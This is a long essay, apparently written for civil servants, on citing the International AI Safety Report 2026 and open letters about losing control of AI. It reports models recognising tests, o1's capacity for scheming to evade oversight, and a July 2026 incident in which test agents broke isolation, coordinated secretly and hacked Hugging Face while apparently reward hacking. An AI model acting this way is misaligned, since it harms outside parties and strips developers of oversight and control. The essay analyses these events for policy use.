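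Situational awareness makes these test results harder to interpret. If a model can recognise a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of safety, and dangerous capabilities may go unnoticed until the model is in use. Bad behaviour is also weaker evidence, because the model may be doing what the artificial situation seems to call for. Officials should therefore avoid presenting any single experiment as proof.

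She can say with more confidence that the evidence has grown. In the interim edition Bengio relied heavily on theory and modest examples, such as chatbots that adjust their stated views to match the user's. By 2025 he could cite testers' conclusion that OpenAI's o1 model had "the basic capabilities needed to do simple" scheming, meaning achieving goals by evading oversight. The 2026 edition includes the experiments above. On the day it came out, Bengio told Transformer that a number of concerns had been "only theoretical until this year".

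### Evidence gaps and the advice to prepare

Bengio and colleagues name several gaps in the evidence. Few researchers have worked out in detail how a loss-of-control scenario would unfold. There is no agreed level of capability at which governments should require safeguards, and capabilities may combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a system has passed it. They find the evidence insufficient to determine whether or how the behaviour of today's AI systems would scale up to loss of control.

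In the 2025 edition, Bengio wrote that evidence from independent evaluators would be especially valuable because companies' economic incentives might bias what they collect about their own systems. The 2026 list of gaps leaves this point out. An official whose colleague dismisses loss-of-control risk as marketing by AI companies can quote Bengio to show that he had considered companies' incentives.

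Because of these gaps, Bengio and colleagues call loss of control a risk "whose likelihood, nature, and timing remains unusually ambiguous", but they write that managing it "could require substantial advance preparation". The decisions they list for policymakers include how to support better testing and whether to make rules about AI systems' access and permissions. They note that keeping AI out of critical systems means losing some of its benefits, while letting it in is dangerous if the safeguards prove weak.

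The word "could" in the sentence about preparation is important. Bengio explained the reasoning behind it in 2025: if the risk is substantial, dealing with it will take a lot of technical work and new government capacity, and if progress is extremely rapid, there may be no time left once the danger is obvious. This argument for starting early is the closest the Report gets to giving advice, and it comes with a reminder that preparation costs money and the risk may never materialise.

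A hostile reader can also object to one of the possible remedies the section lists, which is to separate AI systems' ability to predict from their ability to act, in order to build trustworthy systems that pursue no goals. This is essentially the aim of Bengio's own organisation, LawZero. The complaint is minor, because the section gives the idea a few sentences among many others and doesn't recommend it, but an official should know about the connection before a colleague raises it.

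### Two accurate sentences from the same pages

Suppose an official has room for one sentence on loss of control in a briefing. She wants the strongest one that the 2026 edition will fairly support, and might write:

The International AI Safety Report 2026 says that AI models have become better at planning and undermining oversight. It also says that some experts consider human extinction a plausible result of losing control of such systems, and that managing the risk could require substantial preparation.

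Every part of this has a close equivalent in section 2.2.2. Her sceptical colleague opens the same edition and writes:

According to the International AI Safety Report 2026, current AI systems lack the capabilities to cause loss of control, some experts think AI will never acquire them, and there is not enough evidence to tell whether today's laboratory findings suggest that it will.

This is just as accurate. The sentences don't contradict each other, because the official's is about where the technology is going and how bad the result might be, while her colleague's is about what systems could do when the Report was finished and how much anyone can infer from that. The Report presumably treats them as compatible, since it includes both points in one section.

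The colleague has an advantage, however, in where his material appears. The statement that current systems lack the capabilities is in the executive summary, directly after the definition. The summary's paragraph on loss of control doesn't include the word "extinction", which appears in the section itself, on page 76. The press release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report doesn't list loss of control among its key highlights, and its closest remark is that some models can tell a test from real use. A manager who reads only the first few pages will therefore think the colleague has summarised the Report and the official has searched for the frightening part.

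This limits what the Report can do for her, but it still protects her. To answer her, the colleague has to cite a document that treats loss of control as a subject for scientific assessment, so he can call the risk unproven and distant but no longer science fiction. That is enough for a civil servant who wants to keep an entry in a risk register, because registers are full of such events. A minister who has told parliament that the danger is urgent needs more support than this, and her opponents will read the colleague's sentence aloud.

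She could also lose some protection through her own wording. If she sends only her sentence and her colleague then produces his, the meeting will be about whether she quoted selectively. She can avoid this by putting the concession first: "Current systems lack the capabilities for loss of control, but they are improving in relevant areas, and some experts consider extinction a plausible outcome." This is less alarming than her first version, but the Report's openness about disagreement won't protect her if she leaves the disagreement out.

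Neither sentence gives her a number for the likelihood column. The words "low" and "modest" in the earlier editions described what one group of experts believed, not the writers' own estimate. The closest thing to an overall judgment in the 2026 edition is that the risk has "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". She can use the second half for the impact column.

### What has happened since the evidence closed

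The colleague's sentence depends on the word "current". The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, and some of the underlying experiments used models that were already a year or more old by then. As of October 2026, most companies have replaced the systems that the edition calls "current".

The gap is easiest to measure for autonomous work. Bengio and colleagues state that long-term autonomous operation "is not yet feasible" and that agents "reliably fail on longer tasks". They add that the length of tasks agents can handle has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. The measure comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests how well AI systems work on their own. Its "50% time horizon" is the length of tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

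The Report's documents give three different figures for the length of task that AI agents can complete. In the first Key Update, Bengio reported that the length of task agents complete 50% of the time had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. The 2026 edition gives a lower figure, describing agents as "reliably" completing some tasks of about half an hour, presumably because reliability requires a success rate much higher than 50%. The press release for that edition mentions tasks of "multiple hours". All three can be true, but officials need to check which one they are citing, or they will seem not to understand the source.

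The seven-month figure also understated the recent pace when it appeared. The horizon had gone from 18 minutes to over two hours in twelve months, doubling about every four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Seven months was a correct long-run average, but it included several slow early years. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, which supplies most of the Report's Secretariat, put the doubling time at 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, based on cyber tasks that systems complete 80% of the time.

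Projections based on a seven-month doubling time quickly fall behind METR's estimates. METR's January table gave GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. Doubling every seven months would have taken the best systems to about seven hours by March 2026. That month, METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, so the true figure could be much higher. In March it also corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. This lowers the starting point and, if anything, widens the gap.

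The Report's forecast is probably out of date too. Antena 3's *Deepfake-urile se răspândesc, iar companionii AI devin tot mai populari*, a Romanian summary of the 2026 edition, reports the projection that if the seven-month trend held, systems could manage software tasks of several hours by 2027 and several days by 2030. If the projection refers to tasks that systems complete reliably, METR's 16-hour figure isn't directly comparable, because the system fails half of the tasks of that length.

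The 2026 measurements make "reliably fail on longer tasks" out of date as a general description, but a long horizon doesn't show that any system could keep operating outside human control. METR's tasks have clear goals and nobody trying to stop the system, whereas an agent escaping human control would face people working against it, and a 50% failure rate would soon get it caught.

### Whether the July 2026 incident was loss of control

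The break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because it happened outside the laboratory. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

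The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report had described the mechanism five months earlier. The agents looked for a way around a test, which is reward hacking, and they had far more access to the outside world than OpenAI intended. An official can cite the Report for the mechanism and the published investigations for the event.

The incident must meet two conditions to count as loss of control under the 2026 definition. The first is that the agents operated outside anyone's control. This seems roughly right for several days, because nobody had authorised what they were doing and OpenAI did not yet know about it. One could reply that OpenAI still had the power to stop them and hadn't noticed the need. The first Key Update defines control as the ability to oversee a system and to adjust or halt it. By that definition, OpenAI had lost oversight but could probably still have halted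 the agents.

The second requirement is that regaining control was extremely costly or impossible. On the published facts it was neither, since OpenAI contained the agents once it had identified them. The incident therefore doesn't meet the Report's definition, and an official shouldn't cite it as evidence that loss of control, as the Report defines it, has already happened. The incident doesn't meet the older wording either, but this is less clear, because there was arguably no clear path to regaining control for a few days, if only since nobody was looking for one.

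The UN Panel uses a looser definition. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's press release for the Panel's brief on the incident, says people have lost control of an autonomous system when they "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" it. A few days of undetected hacking comes much closer to meeting that definition, since OpenAI failed to constrain its agents reliably, but the release does not call the incident loss of control. It says the Panel does not predict severe loss of control and does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

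The three conditions that Bengio said had come together in the incident closely resemble those in section 2.2.2, but the section describes greater capability. The July agents could pursue their goal, which was apparently to understand how the test's scoring worked. Bengio and colleagues had in mind systems that could combine several capabilities over long periods and defeat people's attempts to regain control. Nothing published about the July agents shows that they could do that.

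A sceptic could reasonably read the incident as a badly built test that leaked into the real world, and the Panel's "default interpretation" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The Panel also raises a possibility it considers more serious, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Both explanations could be true, since poor security may have let the agents out and their training may explain what they did next.

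Bengio's language now goes well beyond the Report's. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, published on 23 September 2026, he said the agents were "uncontrolled" and took "actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". "Uncontrolled" is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but a critic could easily correct an official who puts it next to the Report's definition.

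The colleague's sentence has aged worse than the official's, because his described the situation as of late 2025, while hers described a trend that has continued faster than the 2026 edition led readers to expect. But she can't use the Report to show him this, because nothing in it is more recent than his evidence. She has to date the Report's judgment and add a second source for what followed. Her entry in the risk register might cite the Report for its first sentence only and the other source for its second: "On evidence published before December 2025, AI systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. In July 2026 AI agents attacked an outside company without authorisation, and their developer then contained them."

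## How open letters compare as sources

Officials who want a newer or blunter source than the Report can use an open letter. Four letters have drawn a lot of attention since 2023, and all four together take no more than 15 minutes to read.

### Four letters, 2023 to 2026

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the first of these letters, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, in March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. Within days, more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed it, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It now has 31,810 signatures.

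The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* followed in May 2023. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and ranks that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of business leaders and academics signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023). The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three Turing Award winners, professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

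The center wrote that people find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a short statement might overcome this. It wanted the statement to help its readers speak up, roughly as a citation helps an official. In the launch announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also said they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that people can discuss without seeming extreme.

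In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a second letter, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, named supporters as politically distant as Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Five Nobel laureates and the actor Stephen Fry also signed.

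An official citing this letter has to be careful with the signatory count and the dates. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories on the day of the launch, 22 October 2025. The statement's website later showed 71,390, of which 5,000 came from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute has since listed 134,015. The institute's website also gives the wrong date for both the statement (22 September 2025) and the press release (March 2026).

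The newest of the four, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July 2026, about a week after OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. Its heading credits it to employees of frontier AI companies, not to a campaign group. A user of the code-sharing site GitHub, akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), copied the list of names that day and counted 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and the rest from elsewhere. The letter's website later showed 1,171, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* gave 1,293. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic; and Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later.

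The table shows how close each letter comes to mentioning loss of control and what its signatories asked for.

| Letter | Closest words to loss of control | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" | At least six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4, or a government moratorium |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | None | That reducing the risk of extinction become a global priority |
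| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | "losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity, and control", in a list of concerns | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" | US support for an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development |

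### Who asked for them and who wrote them

No government commissioned any of the four letters. A campaign group organised the pause letter, and in Doberstein's experiments readers in government trusted advocacy groups less than academics. An official would therefore do better to name a letter's signatories than its organiser. But an official from one of the more than 20 countries that signed the September 2026 letter can cite it as her own government's position, which she can't do with the Report.

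The Future of Life Institute says its staff wrote the pause letter in consultation with AI experts such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and that everyone else learned of the letter when the institute asked them to sign it. Those signatories were therefore agreeing to finished text, whereas the Report's outside reviewers read drafts and could ask for changes.

Less is known about who drafted *Pacing the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), whereas OpenAI could only comment on a draft of the Report. A sceptic could fairly point out that OpenAI, whose agents had just attacked Hugging Face, helped to draft the letter.

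Readers can't easily check the letters' claims either. The pause letter is a partial exception, because its first footnote lists a dozen works to support the claim that AI can pose profound risks. The other three texts contain no references, so a manager who doubts them can judge them only by the signatories' reputations.

### What each letter commits a reader to

The extinction statement avoids policy demands nearly as well as the Report does. Its signatories wanted the risk to be a priority but left governments to decide what that would mean. A civil servant can therefore quote it without appearing to support a particular bill.

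The pause letter is a much worse source for an official to cite because its demand has expired. The proposed six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have ended in the autumn of 2023. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and today's leading models are all well past GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, did expect the wider work to take longer than six months, and it hoped the letter would build political will.

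Signatories of the superintelligence statement asked for a ban on superintelligent AI that could end once certain conditions were met. On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill to ban it permanently, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A colleague is unlikely to notice the difference, so a civil servant who cited the statement that month might have looked as if she was lobbying for the bill.

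*Pacing the Frontier* contains a milder request, since nobody has to slow down until someone decides to use the tools. It is also addressed to the US government, so a Kenyan official who cites it is showing her minister a petition to another government.

### Selection and disagreement

An open letter lists people who agreed with its text, but not those who read it and declined to sign. On the first day, 533 Anthropic employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but we don't know how many considered it and refused. Meta's 62 signatures could mean that its staff were less worried, that they feared their employer, or that fewer of them had heard about the letter. A letter therefore shows that particular people hold a view, but is weak evidence of how common that view is among their colleagues.

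A letter warning about loss of control will get almost no signatures from experts who see AI as a controllable tool, however many others sign. The Report's contributors are also a selected group, since its Chair chose most of them, but he included sceptics.

Signatories also disagree with one another, and some letters show this more than others. The Future of Life Institute conceded that not all signatories agreed entirely with its pause letter, but the letter doesn't show who disagreed or about what. The *Pacing the Frontier* website has 76 personal comments beside the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Financial Express reported that Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder,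 supported the aim but warned that doing it badly could make things worse.

An official who quotes one of these comments is quoting one person speaking in a personal capacity. The Report includes the view of some experts that loss of control is implausible, and the comments contain no equivalent statement. A colleague who holds that view will see it taken seriously in the Report but not in the letter.

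### A plain sentence against a qualified one

The extinction statement lacks the qualifications that surround the Report's sentence on extinction. A listener can repeat the statement after hearing it once, and a minister can read it aloud without losing the chamber's attention.

The letter is less useful on loss of control because it does not specify how AI might cause extinction. An official's colleague could agree with it while thinking of terrorists who use AI to design a virus. If the colleague asks how people would lose control, the official will need the Report's three conditions or her own explanation.

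*Pacing the Frontier* is closer to the subject of loss of control. Its signatories wrote that there is "a real risk" of AI capabilities outrunning people's ability to understand or control them, but they did not describe what other experts think. The statement doesn't use the word "extinction", and readers have interpreted its request differently. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that the signatories had urged the US government to slow the pace of AI. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a request for help in building tools to slow AI "if it ever becomes necessary". Nolan's version is closer to the text. An official who relies on the headlines may tell a meeting that the companies' staff want a slowdown now, though this may be true of only some of them.

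### Three criticisms and the replies

Some critics suspect that signatories are serving their companies' interests. In 2023 the Los Angeles Times asked in its headline on the extinction statement whether the warning was a marketing ploy. The reasoning is that a product that might end the world must be powerful. The employees' letter of 2026 could draw a different version of this complaint. If governments slow every company at once, the leading companies may stay ahead, and nearly half of the first day's signatories worked for one of them.

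One reply is that limits on AI would also cost these companies a great deal, and people don't usually ask for limits on their own product without a reason. President Trump took the same oddity as a sign that the warning was insincere. In September 2026, after several company heads had called for a slowdown, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that might bankrupt them, and he called the idea of AI destroying the world a "hoax", WLRN reported. The better reply is that many signatories have no AI product to sell. The extinction statement was also signed by climate scientists, philosophers and emeritus professors, who gain little if investors think well of OpenAI.

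The second criticism is that nobody can be sure who signed. The pause letter circulated on social media before its planned release, and people added false names, which the Future of Life Institute admitted and called malicious. The institute then improved its checks and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own statement by email or personal contact. Of the 1,134 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day, 267 were anonymous, according to akrolsmir. Employees may have good reasons to hide their names, but an official can't vouch for people she can't identify. She could avoid the problem by citing three or four well-known signatories instead of the total.

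The third criticism is that warnings about the far future distract from harm that AI is doing now. The first work cited in the pause letter's footnotes is a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues on the dangers of large language models. Within days they publicly rejected the letter, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected the harm existing systems were doing to people.

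The institute replied that it was deeply concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that work on one kind of harm does not exclude work on the other. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, likewise wanted governments to address both immediate risks and threats to human existence. These replies seem sincere, but they don't settle how a ministry with four people working on AI should divide their time. The 2026 edition of the Report, with its narrower scope, is open to the same criticism.

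### The same people behind both

Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* records that Bengio, the Report's Chair, signed the pause letter. He also signed the next two letters. Geoffrey Hinton and Russell, who advise the Report, both signed the extinction statement and, according to Ammon News' *Wozniak, Branson, and Hundreds Urge Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'*, the superintelligence statement.

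If an official writes that both the International AI Safety Report and hundreds of leading scientists have warned about losing control of AI, a critic can reply that the same three men stand behind both and that she has counted them twice. The critic would be largely right, because a second source adds weight when it might have contradicted the first, and nobody expected Bengio to sign a letter that contradicted his Report. Citing both will add little for a colleague who trusts Bengio and won't persuade one who doesn't.

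However, the objection weakens the letters more than the Report. Without the people who both signed a letter and worked on the Report, the Report still has its references, the experiments other researchers ran, and reviewers who don't share the Chair's fears. A letter has only its signatories' judgment. Without Hinton and Bengio, the extinction statement would still have the heads of the AI companies, but it would lose the two names the Center for AI Safety listed first.

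The 2026 letter has much less of this overlap, since its signatories came from AI companies, where none of the three men works. Some overlap remains, because Dawn Song, a computer security researcher who advised on the January 2025 edition, signed the extinction statement as a Berkeley professor and *Pacing the Frontier* as a vice-president at Meta. Even so, an official who wants two sources that could have disagreed should pair the Report with the employees' letter. Academics led the Report and company staff signed the letter, so the two groups have different reasons to be wrong.

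### When a letter serves an official better

The chief scientists who signed the July 2026 letter can see systems that their companies haven't released. The letter states that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and the signatories are in a position to know this. The Report's writers don't have inside access to the companies and generally have to wait until someone publishes.

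An open letter can also be more timely. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so it can supply the second source that the official's risk register needed. For example, she might write: "In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, warned of a real risk that AI will advance beyond our ability to understand or control it." No reviewer checked the warning, but the sentence is true and recent, and a manager will find it hard to dismiss a warning from OpenAI's chief scientist as science fiction.

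An open letter is more useful to a minister than to a civil servant. She may have perhaps twenty seconds to answer a question in parliament, which is enough time to say "the heads of the companies that build these systems have said so". Her listeners may never have heard of the Report, but many will know the names of Altman and Bill Gates, who both signed in 2023. Opponents will also find it awkward to mock company heads whose investment they may want.

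Politicians can also sign letters, which civil servants usually can't. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, signed the extinction statement in 2023, and voters have since re-elected him. On 23 July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways to shut them down. This is only one case, but signing early doesn't seem to have done his career much harm.

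### What followed when officials used a letter

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, shared the extinction statement on social media soon after it came out and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". He didn't say whether he agreed. In early June 2023 he announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety, which became the Bletchley summit. The summit can't be credited to the statement alone, because Sunak had already met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. But the statement allowed him to take up extinction from AI in public as other people's concern, which is part of the reason the Report exists.

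António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took a similar position that June. He said that alarm about generative AI was "loudest from the developers who designed it". The campaign group PauseAI later printed those words on a flyer. He also backed the idea of a global AI watchdog modelled on the UN's nuclear agency. No such watchdog exists, though the General Assembly appointed the UN Panel less than three years later.

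Officials can also use a letter without following its request. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the pause letter's warning to urge member states to move faster on UNESCO's existing AI ethics principles, rather than to call for a pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

In September 2026 five state legislators went further. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), they argued that coordinated efforts "to pace the frontier of AI development" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The phrase closely matches the employees' letter of five weeks earlier, which they didn't mention. The employees had asked the US government for tools, while the legislators called on the companies to negotiate a pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it. Nine days later Amodei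 published an essay urging a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed with him. There is no evidence that the legislators' statement prompted the essay.

Members of Congress and a governor then cited the company heads. Senator Ruben Gallego said that "Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping", and Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called the industry leaders' comments a flashing red light, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, replied that an emergency session would mean losing the race with China. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that none of the bills in the House looked close to becoming law. None of the politicians seems to have suffered for raising the subject, so the citations protected them, but they didn't persuade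 the people who controlled the timetable.

By November senators were citing newspaper reports in the same way. Mark Kelly said people inside AI companies were sounding the alarm, and Brian Schatz called the alarm "nearly universal", according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026). Both were reacting to a story based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people in those debates thought the control problem was technical and fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. "Nearly universal" was therefore easy to dispute, and a signed letter would at least have let the senators cite names.

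## How supporting governments have cited the Report

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the Report on loss of control twice in February 2025, in almost the same words. No other minister in a country that helped produce the Report is known to have done so since. When Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told MPs in November 2026 that AI might outpace human control, he relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute.

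The examples below come from two kinds of search. Searching for the Report's name turns up plenty of publicity but misses officials who used a finding without naming its source. Starting from officials who raised loss of control and checking what they cited shows how often they chose something else. The examples lean heavily towards Britain, which publishes its parliament's debates, ministers' letters and written answers in English. The searches didn't systematically cover documents from the EU institutions, India, Singapore, China or any country's defence and intelligence services, so a country's absence isn't evidence that its officials ignored the Report. Neither method would find a ministry's internal risk register, where a mid-level civil servant would be most likely to use the Report.

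### Launch days and summits

On 29 January 2025, the day the first full edition came out, Kyle (2025) sent a copy to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology. His letter began with the government's plan to use AI for economic growth. He described the edition as a scientific evidence base and noted that it makes no policy recommendations. The only finding he passed on was that people will benefit from AI safely only if its risks are appropriately managed, and he did not name any of those risks. The letter does little more than mention the Report, since hardly anyone would dispute that finding.

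His department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was more enthusiastic. DSIT's *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit* predicted that the edition would become "the global handbook on AI safety". It also said that 30 countries and three international bodies had nominated the edition's 100 experts, but they had nominated only the Panel, about a third of the total. Because DSIT commissioned the Report, an official could reasonably trust this claim and repeat the error.

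According to the release, the edition would inform the Paris summit in February. Bengio presented it at a university in the city as researchers gathered for the summit. Hürriyet Daily News' *International report warns against loss of control over AI* quoted him as saying that humans might eventually lose control of AI systems, which might act from "their own will to survive". He also called for heavier international regulation and said his greatest fear was that humanity could disappear within ten years. The Report contains neither the call for regulation nor the ten-year timeframe, so an official who cited the newspaper's headline might have had to defend the Chair's opinions.

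The closing statement from the governments in Paris dealt mainly with inclusivity and sustainability, according to a later House of Lords Library briefing. Britain did not sign the statement. Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, told a fellow peer that the government agreed with much of it but did not think it gave enough practical clarity on global governance. So the first summit after the full Report appeared gave officials little they could quote as their own government's view on loss of control.

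The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. In the launch release, the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report wrote that the findings would inform discussions there. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, began his statement with the importance of trust and confidence in AI. India's minister had already written a foreword about immature frameworks for managing risk. Neither minister raised loss of control in these texts. It is hard to check whether the findings did inform the summit, because delegates can read a report without mentioning it.

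Within hours of the new edition's publication, Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor, told the House of Lords that its key findings included AI capabilities improving faster than anticipated, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked DSIT to set up a group of experts to study what this faster progress towards superintelligent AI might mean. Lord Leong, answering for the government, described the AI Security Institute's tests of models for deception and self-replication but did not address the Report.

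Tarassenko joined an exchange on superintelligence that another peer had started, so he could have made the same request on any other day, but the Report gave him a topical reason to make it. The finding he cited is about the speed of progress, which isn't a risk in itself, so his remark only loosely fits the category of citations on other risks.

The same exchange showed what happens when speakers don't name a source. Leong said some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. Lord Ranger said most experts predicted artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all". Neither named an expert or was asked to.

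### Peter Kyle in Munich

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of defence and foreign ministers, military officers and diplomats. He announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) later told Onwurah that the change better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks.

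In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle began by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". He then described harm that had already happened, including the theft of $25 million by criminals who impersonated bank officials on a video call, before turning to AI agents. He said the Report, "led by Yoshua Bengio", warned that without people directing these systems, "we must consider the possibility" of risks coming from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Shortly afterwards, he said that losing oversight and control of advanced AI systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs".

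The minister attributed the milder of his two claims, about risks that come from the model itself, to the Report. Such a risk could be a chatbot giving bad medical advice. He made the alarming claim, that losing control would be a catastrophe, in his own voice. If he cited the Report for protection, he did so for the claim that needed it less, though listeners who had just heard Bengio's name may not have noticed that the alarming claim was the minister's own.

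Kyle also left out the January 2025 edition's reassurance about current systems and its account of the disagreement among experts. His line "We don't yet know the full extent of these risks" was a fair summary for a speech, but the speech did not mention that some experts thought the scenario implausible.

Ten days later, Kyle (2025) repeated the sentence about the Report almost word for word in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, but left out the catastrophe and the mention of artificial general intelligence. He or his staff may just have been trimming, since the statement is shorter than the speech and also leaves out other striking details, such as the $25 million theft. The omissions therefore don't show that he kept for the formal record only what he could attribute to somebody else.

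He would almost certainly have raised loss of control without the Report. Earlier in the speech he had listed how AI could undermine human control among the Institute's research topics, and the Bletchley Declaration had mentioned issues of control more than a year before. He also had a reason to cite the Report besides protection, because his own department had commissioned it and he was telling allies about Britain's work on AI. A minister from a country that had only nominated a panel member would be a better test, but no example has turned up.

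Kyle's speech is also the closest of these examples to a defence citation, because he was speaking to defence officials. But he was a technology minister. A citation in a defence ministry's own strategy would be stronger evidence that defence officials use the Report, since the ministry would have chosen it when it also had its own sources to draw on.

### A briefing that no speaker quoted

In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, included loss of control in his annual public account of threats, speaking of future AI systems "which may evade human oversight and control". He cited nobody in the passage that the House of Lords Library quotes. He said he was choosing his words carefully because of the risk of hype, that he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios", and that people would expect MI5 to be thinking about such things. The head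 of a security service can raise remote dangers without citing a source because it is his job to worry about them.

In January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, secured a debate about this warning, and the Library prepared a briefing for the peers taking part. The briefing relied heavily on the January 2025 edition, and ten of the 18 references in its section explaining the risk are to the Report. The Library took the distinction between passive and active loss of control from the Report, along with much of its explanation of misalignment and deception.

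The Library also used the Report to limit the claim. "Experts agree that AI systems are currently not capable of undermining human control," its staff wrote, with a footnote to the 2025 edition and the first Key Update. They then added the Report's observation that some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the relevant capabilities. This is the section's clearest example of the Report supporting a narrower claim. Peers could have quoted the passage to argue either that the government should wait or that it should act.

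Fairfax's question set the subject of the briefing, so the Library's staff would have covered loss of control in any case. Without the Report, they would have had to assemble the explanation from separate papers and decide which experts to trust, which is awkward for people whose job is to be impartial. This supports the view that the Report suits civil servants who have to write a defensible paragraph about a subject they did not choose. Using the Report did not prevent every mistake, though, as the staff wrote that the 30 countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned it, when Britain had.

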